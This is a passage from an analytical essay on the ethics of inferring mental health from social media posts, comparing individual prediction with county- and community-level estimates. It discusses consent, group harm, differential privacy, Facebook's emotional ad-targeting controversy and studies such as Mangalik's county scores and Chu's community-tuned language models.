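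Most of the young people interviewed in the UK for *#BeSeen*, a 2024 study of sharing self-harm images, were happy for researchers to use their posts, but stressed that they wanted a say. "They need to ask first," one said. "If they ask, I wouldn't mind." This suggests that much of the opposition is to being left out of the decision, which a better algorithm wouldn't fix.

### Public posts and lives at stake

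Defenders of individual-level inference reply that users chose to make their posts public. Ford and colleagues' 2021 review of 47 reports and articles found commentators willing to allow research on public posts without consent, provided that users stayed anonymous. That seems a reasonable rule for a study that publishes only general findings. But a system that offers help has to identify the person, so it can't meet that condition. The argument from public posts therefore supports research better than it supports the interventions that are supposed to justify that research.

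The other reply is that monitoring may save a life. Doctors treat unconscious patients without asking them, and Samaritans appealed to a similar exception in data protection law. Information Rights and Wrongs answered that the exception covers emergencies when nobody can reasonably get consent, whereas Samaritans could have invited people to sign up to have Radar monitor their own tweets.

If Toomey is right that people at risk would often refuse, an opt-in system would miss many of the people it is meant to help. But an emergency normally justifies acting without consent only on the person in danger, and this software must read everybody's posts to find that person. Without figures for how many people the software helps, the argument from saving lives supports a carefully measured trial more strongly than a permanent programme.

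### What opting in costs

Asking people to volunteer their data answers the consent objection most directly. Marks wants suicide prediction programmes to be opt-in only, and a project called OurDataHelps already collects donated posts for mental health research. The best example of research with donated data is De Choudhury's work with clinicians at Northwell Health, a US hospital group. Since 2018 they have recruited more than 350 patients with psychotic disorders such as schizophrenia, who agreed to share their entire Facebook archives and several years of medical records.

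The team knew when patients had been hospitalized with a relapse, so it could train a model on their healthy periods and look for departures from them. The model detected 79% of relapses a month in advance, but it wrongly flagged 29% of healthy periods, and about a third of its warnings were false. Because the labels came from hospital admissions, they avoid the weakness of the substitutes that most of the field uses. Consent improved the science here, since no one could properly have linked the records to the posts without it.

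The drawback of relying on volunteers is that they differ from everyone else. In Ford and colleagues' survey, 70% of people aged 16 to 24 would consent to the analysis of their posts, compared with 32% of those aged 35 to 44. The younger group had only 24 respondents, so the size of the gap is uncertain, but a model trained on volunteers' posts would probably reflect young people's writing more than older people's. People who had experienced depression were also less willing than others (41% compared with 53%), though this difference wasn't statistically significant. If the difference is real, the people researchers most need to study are less likely to take part.

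The Northwell patients are also unusual because all of them already had a diagnosis and a doctor. A model that recognises their relapses may be useless for people who have never sought help, and supporters give those people as the main reason for scanning social media. Researchers can correct for age by giving more weight to older donors, but they can't easily correct for whatever makes people refuse to donate, since they have no data on those who refused.

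Consent to training a model also doesn't cover everyone the model is later used on. The University of Bristol's *The Data Hazards of mental health prediction* lists this among the dangers of the university's own project, since someone could apply a finished model to people who were never in the study. Data donation can secure the consent of the 350 participants, but not of other people whose posts are later analysed with the model.

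## The case for estimating communities instead

Supporters of community-level estimates think researchers can avoid most consent problems by not trying to identify anyone. Health authorities have long counted deaths, infections and hospital admissions without asking each person's permission, and used the resulting rates to decide where to send vaccines, staff and money. Few people consider a county's flu rate an invasion of privacy, and supporters see no reason to treat its depression rate differently.

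### Why public health wants rates

Public health officials call this work surveillance, meaning the routine collection and analysis of health data. In its ethical guidelines, the World Health Organization (WHO, 2017) describes surveillance, when conducted ethically, as the foundation of programmes that promote well-being across a population. WHO adds that surveillance can help reduce inequalities, presumably because governments need to know which places are worst off to send them more help.

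This system covers mental health poorly. Mangalik and colleagues point out that the most comprehensive US surveys ask only broad questions, such as how many "mentally unhealthy days" a person has had, and mostly publish results once a year for whole states. None of the main surveys regularly assesses anxiety. If a county's largest employer closes in March, the effect on residents may not appear in any official figure until the following year, and then only as a tiny part of a state average. People may also hide a stigmatised illness from an interviewer. Social media posts appear every day, and people write them without being asked about their health.

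Estimating groups also has a statistical advantage, because a signal too weak to judge one person can still be good enough for a group. *Machine learning of language use on Twitter reveals weak and non-specific predictions* found that a person's tweets are a poor guide to that person's mental health. But it also argues that such weak signals are scientifically useful, and notes that adverse childhood experiences, an accepted risk factor, predict mental health problems at age 18 with a score of only 0.58, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. If the software's errors about different people are independent, averaging the estimates for 200 people makes the typical error about fourteen times smaller. Averaging does not reduce errors that everyone shares. If a word that used to signal distress becomes a popular joke, every user's estimate shifts in the same direction, and so does the average.

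Supporters care most that a community rate does not name anyone. *Social media interventions for precision public health* separates studies that combine public posts to model a population, such as its vaccine coverage or deaths from heart disease, from studies that predict an individual's personal attributes. Researchers can also share population results more freely. The team that studied bipolar disorder in 2019 withheld its classifiers, whereas Mangalik and colleagues published their weekly scores for US counties, which contain no entries for individual people.

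The comparison with flu is imperfect because a flu count usually starts with patients who went to a doctor, while a county's depression score starts with people who only went online. *Social Media as a Tool for Public Health*, a review of such monitoring, warns that collecting posts without telling their authors can capture health details they never meant to share widely. Supporters can answer that the details never leave the researchers' computers, but it is for the people who wrote the posts to decide whether that is enough.

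### What Twitter users said about it

For *Ethical issues in using Twitter for population-level depression monitoring*, Mikal, Hurst and Conway (2016) put the question to 26 Twitter users in five two-hour focus groups. The groups met in a city in the western United States in March and April 2015, around the time Samaritans permanently closed Radar. Sixteen participants said they had at some point received a professional diagnosis of depression.

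Most participants accepted the use of public tweets to monitor depression if researchers kept the results anonymous and aggregated. Some reasoned that because Twitter was free and public, they had to accept losing control of their data. Others thought the public benefit outweighed the loss of privacy, and one woman compared the monitoring to fluoride in drinking water, which people also get without much choice. A woman with a history of depression thought flu monitoring was "kind of" cool because it showed where to send vaccines. She said she would be more comfortable "being identified just in the group".

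Even so, two people in separate groups called the monitoring of depression "creepy", although the researchers were asking about overall rates. One of them supported it anyway, saying, "You're screaming into the void, and someone is listening." When the researchers asked what was creepy about it, participants mostly described things that happen to individuals, such as software taking their words out of context or other people learning that they were ill. One woman imagined an algorithm telling her that she seemed low, and thought it would make her feel lower.

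Mikal and colleagues concluded that participants had trouble separating aggregated data from data about individuals, which is probably true of some of them. But several pointed out that a tool for predicting a community's depression rate could also identify the people in it who were depressed. One man said that relatives who knew about his depression already asked whether he had taken his medication if he sounded cranky. His worry doesn't look like confusion, because some methods, including the county measure described below, score each user before calculating the average.

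Participants didn't all object to individual inference either. They liked the idea of a therapist using software to follow a patient's mood between appointments, with the patient's consent. Some also thought software might notice people whose friends ignore them, and one man admitted that he unfollowed anyone who posted vaguely about a terrible life. Participants seemed to care more about who would see the result and whether the person had agreed than about whether the estimate described an individual or a community. So their views don't support a simple rule that only community estimates are acceptable.

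They also doubted the estimates would be accurate. One man with a history of depression said he withdrew from social media when he felt down, which would leave the software little to read at those times. A woman with no history of depression never posted anything negative, even on bad days. Another participant asked why anyone should expect public health to be more accurate than targeted advertising.

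Many participants thought that anyone who left their account public had agreed to the analysis. Some of them wrongly believed that deleting tweets removed them from view, or that nobody could reach old tweets because Twitter's own pages wouldn't scroll back that far. Mikal and colleagues add that people with less experience of the internet are probably less likely to protect their data, and so more likely to "consent" without knowing it. Participants wanted Twitter to explain plainly how data would be used when someone opened an account, and not in what one called "a wall of text that no one ever reads".

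The 26 participants had an average age of 27. Most were men, and the researchers recruited most of them through a city's page on Reddit. People who answer an advertisement for a study may be more relaxed about research than those who don't. The groups also met before the Cambridge Analytica scandal. Still, their general preference for overall figures matches the larger survey in Golder and colleagues' review.

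### A weekly score for each county

The county measure that Mangalik and colleagues published in 2024 is the most developed attempt to supply what public health lacks. They began with 2.7 billion tweets from 2019 and 2020, posted by 2.6 million accounts that they could place in a US county. When a tweet had no coordinates, they used the location in the user's profile, which had matched human judgement 93% of the time in an earlier test. They avoided software that guesses location from a person's vocabulary because they were going to use the same vocabulary to estimate mental health.

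The researchers kept only English tweets that the user seemed to have written personally, so they dropped retweets, duplicates and anything containing a link. This also removed many tweets from automated accounts. About a billion tweets from 2.2 million people remained, from counties that together hold about 92% of the US population. A person counted in a given week only if they had posted at least three times that week. That rule removed 37% of the weekly records, but a score based on a single tweet would have been mostly noise.

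The software then scored each person for each week. It used a list of 5,469 words, each with one weight for depression and another for anxiety, from a model first trained on Facebook posts. The researchers had removed common first names and words that people used very differently on Twitter than on Facebook. The software calculated a person's depression score by multiplying the frequency of each listed word by its depression weight, adding up the results, and limiting the total to a range from 0 to 5. Someone who used many positively weighted words got a high score, whatever the sentences meant.

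Next came the average for the county. Twitter users are younger and slightly better educated than other Americans, so a plain average would mostly describe the young. The researchers therefore gave more weight to people from groups that Twitter under-represents, using software to estimate each user's demographic group. The county's score is the weighted average:

county score = sum of (each user's score × that user's weight) ÷ sum of the weights

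Suppose a county had only two users, one scoring 2 with a weight of 1 and the other scoring 3 with a weight of 2. The plain average would be 2.5 and the weighted average about 2.7. Opinion polls correct their samples in much the same way, except that pollsters normally ask people their age and education.

### Why 200 users, and what happens to small counties

A county's score shouldn't depend on which of its residents happened to tweet that week. To test this, the researchers split a county's users at random into two halves and compared the halves' average scores. They expressed the gap in standard deviations, a measure of how spread out the scores are, and subtracted it from 1, so a result of 0.9 means that the halves differed by a tenth of a standard deviation. With at least 50 users a week the result was above 0.8, and with 200 it reached 0.9. They therefore required at least 200 users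 for a reliable weekly score, and this minimum also makes it harder to work back from a county's score to one resident.

The tweet-based measure was more consistent than Gallup's survey question on sadness. In a comparison of how reliably each method told counties apart over a year, on a scale where 1 is perfect, the tweets scored 0.97 and the Gallup question scored 0.33 with at least 50 people per county. With at least 200, the scores were 0.99 and 0.87. This consistency doesn't show that the measure is accurate, because two halves of a county would agree just as well if the word list measured something else, such as sarcasm.

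The minimum also limits how local the figures can be. Only 366 of the more than 3,000 counties in the United States had 200 qualifying users a week. To avoid discarding the rest, which were mostly rural, the researchers pooled the small counties of each state into a "super county" and used its score if it reached 200 users. This added 9,394 weekly results to the original 35,353. Pooling is better than leaving rural people out, but a health officer in one of those counties gets a figure for a large part of the state, which is close to what the official surveys already provided.

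### How the county scores compare with surveys

To check the scores, Mangalik and colleagues compared them with a Gallup survey that asked Americans about sadness and worry during 22 weeks of 2020. Nationally, weekly anxiety scores from tweets correlated with worry at 0.67, which is fairly strong, but depression scores correlated with sadness at only 0.34. The researchers didn't treat the Gallup results as the correct answer, since sadness and worry aren't the same as depression and anxiety disorders.

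Agreement between tweets and survey answers was strongest for the nation and weaker for smaller places and shorter periods. In a 2023 preprint of the study, Mangalik and colleagues found the weakest agreement for single counties in single weeks. The coefficient linking tweets to survey answers on depression was 0.58 for the nation each week and 0.25 for counties each week. For anxiety, it was 1.58 for the nation and 0.37 for counties.

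The researchers suggest that the county scores may reflect local changes that don't follow the national trend, but noise could produce the same pattern. Gallup had too few answers per county to show which explanation is right. The team later put the average at 8.75 a week, far below the 50 they consider the minimum. The main difficulty with the case for fast, local estimates is that they are most useful where no survey reaches, and nobody can check them directly there.

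Indirect checks were more encouraging. Across 262 counties, the tweet scores correlated more strongly than Gallup's answers did with county statistics such as income, unemployment, violent crime and suicide. However, people in poorer places may write differently, so the word list could partly be measuring income. The scores also tended to rise in weeks of 2020 with major events and fall back in other weeks. The researchers took the events from two news outlets' lists so that they couldn't choose convenient ones. Both the depression scores and Gallup's figures rose after the murder of George Floyd.

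Mangalik and colleagues don't claim to measure illness, and they say they can't tell whether people who use depressive language meet the criteria for depression or whether a rise in such language leads to more diagnoses. They also say that anyone using the method on another platform, or on Twitter after its change of ownership, would need to validate it again. The published scores end in 2020, so the method is currently more useful as evidence of what is possible than as a service for health departments.

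### Measuring what an event does to a county

With weekly scores, researchers can also study whether an event changed a community's mental health. In *Inferring Effects of Major Events through Discontinuity Forecasting of Population Anxiety*, Mangalik, Deshpande and colleagues (2025) studied the first COVID-19 case in each of 361 counties. For each county they took nine weeks of anxiety scores on either side of the event, leaving a one-week gap because people might not have heard the news immediately. They fitted one straight line to the scores before the event and another to the scores after it. The estimated effect is the distance between the two lines at the event.

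Anxiety rose by an average of 1.13 standard deviations of a county's own scores. When the researchers gave counties random dates instead, the average rise was close to zero. Gallup's survey couldn't have supported this analysis because it has no data from before the pandemic.

The random dates show that the method doesn't find jumps everywhere, but they don't prove that the local case caused this jump. All the counties had their first cases within about ten weeks in early 2020, when the whole country was watching the same news and states were closing schools and businesses. A county could have become anxious in March whether or not anyone there was infected. The researchers acknowledge both the short window and the possibility that national news raised anxiety before the virus arrived.

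The differences between counties may be more useful to a health department than the average. Anxiety jumped by 1.36 standard deviations in the best-off counties, measured by income and education, and by 0.65 in the worst-off. The team trained models to predict the size of a county's jump using only data from before its first case. For counties held out of training, the best predictions correlated at 0.76 with the actual jumps. The predictions were least accurate for wealthy counties, although these were the most common in the training data.

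Mangalik and colleagues suggest that authorities could use such forecasts to send counsellors to places that are likely to react badly to an event. A county can receive extra counsellors without anyone deciding which residents are anxious. But a hostile reader could use the same forecast to find the communities that are easiest to frighten, and the team warns that someone could use it for targeted political marketing or even violence. The team also trained its models on a single pandemic, so a health department facing a flood or a factory closure would need a new model trained on earlier floods or closures. Some events are too rare for that.

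### Building a model of an online community

Pollsters don't survey online communities, so Chu and colleagues put questions to models tuned to those communities instead. They studied Twitter discussions of dieting, body image and eating disorders, where some groups present eating disorders as a way of life. They argue that screening the members themselves would be impractical and possibly unethical.

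They collected 2.6 million tweets from 557,000 users between October 2022 and March 2023, using search terms that ranged from the promotion of eating disorders to weight loss and body positivity. An algorithm then looked for clusters of users who retweeted one another much more than they retweeted outsiders. This produced many clusters, of which the researchers examined the 20 largest. They gave GPT-4 a sample of 200 posts from each and asked for a one-sentence summary. After reading the summaries, they merged similar clusters, left out the irrelevant ones, and named six communities:

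- pro-eating-disorder
- keto and diet
- weight loss drugs
- body image
- healthy lifestyle and weight loss
- anti-eating-disorder, whose members attack the pro-eating-disorder one

The four clusters behind the pro-eating-disorder label together had almost 85,000 users, and two posted mainly in Spanish and Portuguese.

The researchers made a community-tuned model for each community from Llama-3, a language model that Meta had released for others to adapt. They kept up to 10,000 of the community's tweets, choosing those that another model scored as most like ordinary tweets, so unusual voices were less likely to be included. They paired each tweet with an instruction such as "What would you tweet?" and trained Llama-3 to give the tweet as its response. They added the same 52,000 general examples of instructions and answers for every community so that each model could still do things other than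 tweet.

This last step affects how much a model can reflect its community. A community's own tweets made up at most 16% of its model's training examples, and about 5% for the anti-eating-disorder community, which had only 2,900 suitable tweets.

### How well the models imitated their communities

The researchers compared each tuned model with an ordinary Llama-3 that had 250 of the community's tweets in its prompt. Both models wrote tweets on 27 topics, and the researchers discarded any tweet from a tuned model that was too close to a real one.

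The tuned models did better on most tests. A classifier trained to recognise which community a real tweet came from was right 74% of the time. It scored 0.53 out of 1 on the tuned models' tweets and 0.40 on the ordinary model's. An expert on eating disorders on social media compared 300 pairs of generated tweets and judged the tuned model's tweet the better match in 248. The tuned models also came closer to most communities in emotional tone and hostility.

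The results were less convincing on other measures. The tuned model did better for five communities at generating tweets close in meaning to the real ones, but much worse for weight loss drugs, with a distance of 1.99 against 0.90. Two experts on eating disorders also judged whether 360 tweets, some real and some generated, were harmful. Their agreement was only moderate, and they agreed on both the presence and the type of harm for only 41 tweets, a small number for comparing six communities and three sources.

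All of these tests measure how well a model writes tweets. Even a model with perfect results might copy a community's slang and tone but answer questions about fear of weight gain quite differently from the community's members. Chu and colleagues didn't survey any members to check.

Research on simulated survey respondents suggests that the choice of language model could affect a community's result as much as the community does. *The Limits of Simulated Societies* (2026) told models what kind of person to imitate, then compared their answers with those of real people. On one question, two of the models' answers did not vary at all, although people's answers varied widely. On the two questions where the models differed most, accuracy ranged from 7% to 79%. This evidence is indirect, because the models worked mainly from a description of a person and not from a community's tweets.

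### What the models answered

Chu and colleagues gave each model a standard eating disorder screening questionnaire, asking every question 50 times and keeping the most common answer. They applied four criteria to the answers. The first is a score from 0 to 100 for concern about weight and shape, averaged over five questions. The other three are either met or not: treating weight as more important than most things in life, being at least moderately afraid of a small weight gain, and reporting at least three of four unhealthy ways of controlling weight.

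On the first criterion, the pro-eating-disorder model scored 45.0, keto and diet 33.3, weight loss drugs 16.7, body image 15.0, and healthy lifestyle and anti-eating-disorder 13.3 each. The top two models also met the other three criteria. The weight loss drugs model met only the one about controlling weight, and the healthy lifestyle model met only the one about its importance. The body image and anti-eating-disorder models met none of the three. The researchers conclude that the pro-eating-disorder community is at high risk, and that the keto and diet community may be a gateway to eating disorders.

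The order looks sensible, and a method that put the anti-eating-disorder community on top would clearly have failed. The scores are harder to interpret. *The weight concerns scale in Australian adolescents* (Radunz, Jabs and colleagues, 2026), which examines the scale behind the first criterion, gives 47 as the usual cut-off for high risk, and *The Challenges in Designing a Prevention Chatbot for Eating Disorders* uses the same cut-off. The pro-eating-disorder model fell just short of it. The Australian study also gave the scale to 1,022 pupils aged 12 to 17, who averaged 31.8, with girls averaging 39.7. The keto and diet model therefore scored about the same as the average pupil and lower than the average girl. Australian teenagers are a rough comparison for American diet forums, and a model's most common answer isn't a group average, but the numbers don't support the alarm about keto dieters.

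The individual answers, which Chu and colleagues list in an appendix, are stranger. The pro-eating-disorder model most often answered that it worried about its weight "a little less than other people". The keto and diet model and the healthy lifestyle and weight loss model most often answered that they had never been on a diet. Most members of these communities probably wouldn't answer like that. Perhaps the tuning changed the models' tweets more than their questionnaire answers, which would make sense given how much general material was in the training. The published results don't include answers from an untuned Llama-3, which would have been a useful comparison.

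Some of the published results also contradict the answers they are based on. The anti-eating-disorder model most often answered that it was moderately afraid of gaining weight. That should meet the third criterion, but the researchers marked it as not met, even though they evidently counted the answer for 10 of the 13.3 points in the model's score. On the fourth criterion, the keto, body image and healthy lifestyle models have identical answers in the appendix, but only the keto model is marked as meeting it. These may be errors in the tables and not in the analysis. The keto discrepancy matters more because that community's high risk was the study's only surprising result.

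The pro-eating-disorder finding was much less surprising. Before any tuning, GPT-4 had already described this community, in a one-sentence summary, as often promoting disordered eating. A content moderator could have learned as much from reading a few dozen posts. The questionnaire is worth the trouble only if it reveals something that reading doesn't, and the study has no clear and reliable example of that. Chu and colleagues presented the work at a major computational linguistics conference in 2025, and its more lasting contribution is probably the method of tuning and testing the models.

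The questionnaire is fairly accurate when people answer it themselves. According to the prevention chatbot study, its sensitivity is 0.90 for anorexia but only 0.55 for purging disorder, and its specificity ranges from 0.78 to 0.99 depending on the condition. Nobody has established comparable figures for a language model answering on behalf of thousands of people.

### The researchers' own ethics statement

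In an ethics statement, Chu and colleagues explain why they prefer studying communities to studying individuals. They write that predicting a person's mental illness from their posts raises serious concerns because the user has not consented, even if the posts are public. They argue that aggregating users' data can address these concerns "without infringing on individual autonomy" and still give policymakers something useful. They offer little argument for this beyond saying that the result describes a group. Before training, they removed identifying details from the tweets, since many mentioned diagnoses or personal struggles and came from users who had assumed they were anonymous.

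The statement then lists remaining risks. The first is false diagnosis, because a label for the whole community will be wrong for some members, who could lose posts or accounts as a result. The researchers also expect a community model to leave out minorities within the group, because it approximates what is typical.

Their longest warning concerns a chilling effect. They fear that psychological profiling of communities will lead to increasingly intrusive monitoring, and that members might censor themselves or leave because they worry that what they reveal could bring an involuntary intervention. This would damage the trust that makes a support community useful. They also mention that advertisers could exploit the results, and that someone could use the method to produce harmful content in a community's own voice.

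They weigh all this against the danger of doing nothing. Anorexia is one of the deadliest mental disorders, and they cite evidence that taking part in pro-eating-disorder communities raises the risk of illness. They think the estimates would help moderators find harmful communities and intervene.

Moderating online communities is a different use of these estimates from the one that makes the public-health argument attractive. A county with a high anxiety score might get more counsellors, whom residents are free to ignore, but an online community with a high risk score might have its posts removed, which members can't opt out of. Chu and colleagues recommend that human moderators check the model's decisions, particularly when the model's confidence is low. A moderator can tell whether a community's posts encourage harmful behaviour, but would know no better than the researchers whether its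 members would have given the same answers as the model.

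## The case that communities can be harmed without anyone being named

People can act on an estimate of a community's mental health without identifying any of its members. Critics of community-level estimates argue that aggregation protects individuals from exposure but not from group harm, which is harm people suffer because of what someone concludes about a group they belong to. It can affect even members who never posted or who refused to take part.

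### The Havasupai and their blood

In the best-known older case, about 200 members of the Havasupai, a small Native American tribe in the Grand Canyon, gave blood to Arizona State University researchers in the early 1990s. The tribe had a very high rate of diabetes, and donors understood that the researchers were looking for its cause, but the consent form covered behavioural and medical disorders in general. Researchers later used the samples to study schizophrenia, inbreeding and the ancient migrations of the tribe's ancestors.

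Carletta Tilousi, a member of the tribe, found out in 2003 when she attended a doctoral student's presentation at the university. The tribe banned the university's staff from its land, and a lawsuit followed. The university settled in 2010, paying $700,000 to 41 members and returning the remaining blood, so no court decided whether the broad consent form had been enough.

Part of the complaint is about consent, since donors gave blood for one purpose and researchers used it for others. But research on schizophrenia or inbreeding in a tribe of several hundred people can stigmatise members who gave no blood as much as those who did. The migration research also contradicted the tribe's account that its people began in the canyon. Removing every donor's name would not have prevented either problem, because the research was about the Havasupai as a people. A defender of the researchers could reasonably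 say that a true finding about ancient migration wrongs nobody. That defence is weaker for schizophrenia, because the finding could affect how outsiders treat people alive today.

### Privacy for a group

Taylor, Floridi and van der Sloot (2017), in *Group Privacy*, brought together lawyers, philosophers and social scientists to discuss this kind of harm. They point out that data analysis mostly deals in "types, not tokens". An advertiser or a health department wants to know how a kind of person behaves rather than what any particular person does. Because privacy law mostly protects individuals, the three also ask whether it should protect a privacy interest that belongs to the group itself. *Big Data and Large Numbers of People* argues that it should, and compares this interest to self-determination, which a nation holds as a whole.

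The comparison suits the Havasupai, who have a government and a shared history. It is much less suited to the clusters of retweeters that Chu and colleagues studied, because the people in them don't know the clusters exist. Some philosophers reply that such groups need protection more than others, since their members can't organise or complain. On the strictest version of this view, researchers wrong a group by labelling it without its agreement, even if the label is accurate and nobody acts on it.

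That seems too strict, because it would mean that a health department wrongs a county's residents by publishing their flu rate. A more modest claim is enough for most purposes. Members of a group have ordinary interests in getting jobs, insurance and fair treatment, and a conclusion about the group can damage those interests for all of them at once. This claim doesn't depend on whether a cluster of retweeters can hold rights.

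### Consenting on behalf of strangers

Individual consent does little to prevent group harm. Barocas and Nissenbaum (2014) make this point about commercial data in *Big Data's End Run Around Procedural Privacy Protections*, which describes how the US retailer Target learned to predict pregnancy. Target knew that a few customers were pregnant because they had used its baby shower registry. Its analysts worked out which purchases set these women apart, then looked for the same purchases in other customers' records. The company could then estimate which other customers were pregnant, even if they had not disclosed it.

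Barocas and Nissenbaum use the term "tyranny of the minority" for cases where a few people's willingness to disclose determines what a company can infer about everyone else. Refusing to share data makes less difference as more people agree, because once those who agree are a representative sample, the company needs little data from anyone else.

De Choudhury and colleagues' 2013 study used volunteers' data to train a program that could be run on any Twitter account, including those of people who had not volunteered. A community estimate also covers people with no account. A county's score may be based on a few hundred Twitter users, but an insurer or employer could apply it to any resident.

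In *Predictive privacy*, Mühlhoff (2023) argues that privacy law should cover predictions. He defines a violation of predictive privacy as predicting personal information about an individual or group, without their knowledge or against their will, in a way that could lead to unequal treatment. The prediction doesn't have to be correct. A study may find that smoking and cancer are correlated across a population, but treating Alice as a likely cancer patient because she smokes is a guess about one person. Mühlhoff calls this step from the population to the individual the "prediction gap".

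This kind of violation can happen without anyone stealing records or re-identifying people in an anonymous dataset. Mühlhoff notes that anonymous data are enough to train a predictive model, and that the EU's main data protection law, the GDPR, doesn't restrict the use of anonymous data. Users who agree to share their data are therefore also deciding for other people. Mühlhoff wants affected groups to be able to collectively exercise the rights that the law now gives to individuals, such as access and deletion.

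Mühlhoff's definition covers too much. Mangalik and colleagues forecast which counties an event will make most anxious. Those counties don't know about the forecasts, and sending them extra counsellors is unequal treatment. Read literally, the definition makes both this and a higher insurance premium wrong. Mühlhoff accepts that prediction has good uses and worries mainly about the power of large companies, but his definition needs a further test of who gains from the prediction.

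### The smoking argument

The strongest reply comes from work on differential privacy, a method of adding random noise to published figures so that one person's presence barely changes them. Dwork (2011), one of its inventors, imagines a smoker called Mary. A study finds that smoking causes cancer, and Mary's insurance premiums rise. They would have risen whether or not her data were in the study, so the harm came from the finding rather than her participation. The finding also helped her, because she then joined a programme to stop smoking.

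*Statistical Inference is Not a Privacy Violation*, a response to a paper about the US census, uses a similar example. Medical research has established a link between smoking and cancer, so anyone who knows that 40-year-old Mr. S smokes can conclude, without seeing his medical records, that his risk of cancer is higher than average.

The argument depends on which two situations one compares. Mary's premium is the same whether or not she joins the study, but it differs depending on whether the study takes place at all. Differential privacy covers only the effect of her joining, for good reason. A guarantee that no finding would ever affect anyone would rule out useful research, including the studies that let doctors warn smokers.

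So the smoking argument refutes the claim that a county's depression rate violates each resident's privacy. It also gives a better account of who is to blame, because an insurer raised Mary's premium, and a legislature can forbid that without forbidding the research.

It doesn't show that community estimates are harmless, and Dwork accepts that the finding harmed Mary. Mary's case is also unusually favourable, because she heard about the finding and could lower her risk of cancer by stopping smoking. A member of the keto and diet community can do very little with the news that a language model gave worrying answers on the community's behalf. If a platform hid the community's posts because of that score, the members would be harmed and get nothing in return.

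The promise also applies to one person at a time. In a large community, researchers could truthfully tell each member that their own tweets made almost no difference to the result, even though the members' tweets together produced it and the label applies to all of them.

In *How machine learning methods that claim to protect privacy fuel discrimination*, Mühlhoff calls predictive privacy and differential privacy "antagonists". He thinks a promise of anonymity makes people more willing to hand over sensitive data, which companies then use to train models that sort everyone else. He also suspects industry promotes differential privacy for this reason, though he gives no evidence about companies' motives. But the two ideas can coexist, since a government could require noise in published figures and also forbid insurers to use those figures.

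### What Facebook told an advertiser

The smoking argument looks much weaker when only someone who wants to exploit the finding receives it. On 1 May 2017 the newspaper The Australian reported on a leaked document containing research that Facebook had shared with an advertiser. According to CBS News, the document covered more than six million young people in Australia and New Zealand. It described Facebook's ability to identify "moments when young people need a confidence boost", and when they felt "worthless" or "insecure".

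In *Comments on Research and Ad Targeting* (2017), Facebook called the premise of the story misleading. It said an Australian researcher had done the analysis to help marketers understand how people express themselves, that nobody had used it to target ads, and that the data were "anonymous and aggregated". It also said it offered no tools for targeting people by emotional state, but admitted that the research hadn't gone through its usual review.

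Mumbrella's *Facebook rejects claims it targets 'insecure' teens* reports that Australia's online safety regulator for children said it "understands" that the data were anonymous and aggregated. That wording suggests the regulator was relying on what Facebook had told it. The Center for Digital Democracy, an American campaign group, objected in a letter to Facebook that the company had studied young people's moods without their knowledge, including when in the week they expressed particular emotions.

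If everything in Facebook's statement was true, the advertiser received a community-level estimate with no names or individual scores. If it learned when in the week teenagers felt worst, it could still buy advertising at those times and reach many unhappy teenagers without knowing who they were. Differential privacy wouldn't have prevented this, because the noise needed to hide one teenager barely changes a figure about six million. Mary learned what her insurer learned and could act on it, but the teenagers learned about the research only through a leak, after an advertiser had already seen it.

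Sarah Wynn-Williams, a global policy director at Facebook until it fired her in 2017, disputes the company's account. In April 2025 she told a US Senate subcommittee that Facebook could identify when users aged 13 to 17 felt worthless, helpless or like a failure, and shared this information with advertisers. She also said that when a 13-year-old girl deleted a selfie, Facebook treated it as a good moment to sell her a beauty product (Lima-Strong, 2025, *Transcript*). In written answers to senators, she called emotional targeting "widespread" during her years at the company (*Questions for the Record for Sarah Wynn-Williams*, 2025). Meta has described her memoir as a mix of old claims and "false accusations" about its executives.

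Wynn-Williams worked on policy, not on advertising systems, and she is in a legal dispute with Meta, but she testified under oath. Grassley (2025), who chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee, wrote to Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, that the 2017 denial "appears misleading". His letter quotes messages from two other employees. Joel Kaplan, then a vice-president, asked whether the company really couldn't confirm that it didn't target people "on the basis of insecurity or how someone is feeling", and Rob Sherman, then deputy chief privacy officer, replied, "That's correct, unfortunately." Sherman may have meant that advertisers could reach insecure people indirectly, so his reply isn't an admission that Facebook sold such targeting, but it is hard to reconcile with the confident public denial.

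If Wynn-Williams is right, Facebook was making inferences about individual teenagers and describing them as aggregate research. The case would then be a reason to be wary when companies say their research is aggregate, but a weaker example of group harm. Facebook's own account, in which the research was aggregate, is the better example for critics of community estimates.

### Depressive language, ADHD and autism

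Academic findings about groups don't usually go straight to an advertiser, so their effects are harder to trace. *Population-Level Profiling of DSM-5 Depressive Symptom Language Among Twitter Users* (Rizwan, Nabergoj and Demšar, 2026) covers 1.28 million tweets from 792 people who had publicly reported being diagnosed with attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) or autism. Software selected tweets that seemed to describe symptoms of depression and sorted them into nine types. After excluding people with too few such tweets, the researchers compared 466 users with ADHD and 116 autistic users.

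Language about suicidal thoughts was more prominent among the autistic users, and language about problems with concentration and thinking was more prominent among those with ADHD. Both differences were small. A randomly chosen autistic user would score higher for suicidal language than a randomly chosen user with ADHD about 61% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. The researchers can't tell whether autistic users had more suicidal thoughts, described them more openly or worded them differently. They also didn't include people with neither condition, so the study can't show whether either group differs from everyone else.

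The finding fits clinical evidence that autistic adults have a higher risk of suicide, and a charity could use it to argue for better services for autistic people. But an employer could also hear a cruder version, that autistic people are suicidal. Applying that to a job applicant, who might never have used Twitter, would be the ecological fallacy, the mistake of concluding that what is true of a group is true of each member.

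The size of the difference in suicidal language also depended on the software used to select tweets. It was about half as large with an earlier filter, which performed much worse when the researchers checked it. The better filter was still wrong more often about autistic users' tweets than about those of users with ADHD. A group's reputation could therefore change because researchers chose a different program, and the group's members would have no way of knowing.

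Rizwan and colleagues defend their study's ethics partly by saying that they report only aggregate results, citing Mikal and colleagues' focus groups. Those groups discussed monitoring depression among Twitter users in general, which is quite different from comparing two minorities that already face prejudice. Rizwan and colleagues don't describe consulting anyone with either condition. Jaiswal and colleagues, whose models did make predictions about individuals, deleted their autism data for lack of consent. Clinicians already knew that autistic adults were at higher risk, so Rizwan and colleagues' finding adds only a little to the case for better services. That makes it harder to justify leaving autistic people out of the decision.

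### Who could agree for a community

The Havasupai have a tribal council, so researchers who wanted to study schizophrenia had somebody to ask for permission. Counties have elected governments too, which already approve the collection of health statistics. But a government may want an estimate of its residents' mental health for reasons they don't share, and most groups have no government. Autistic people have many organisations, some run by autistic people and others by parents, and these often disagree. A researcher who consulted only one could easily choose the one most likely to approve the study.

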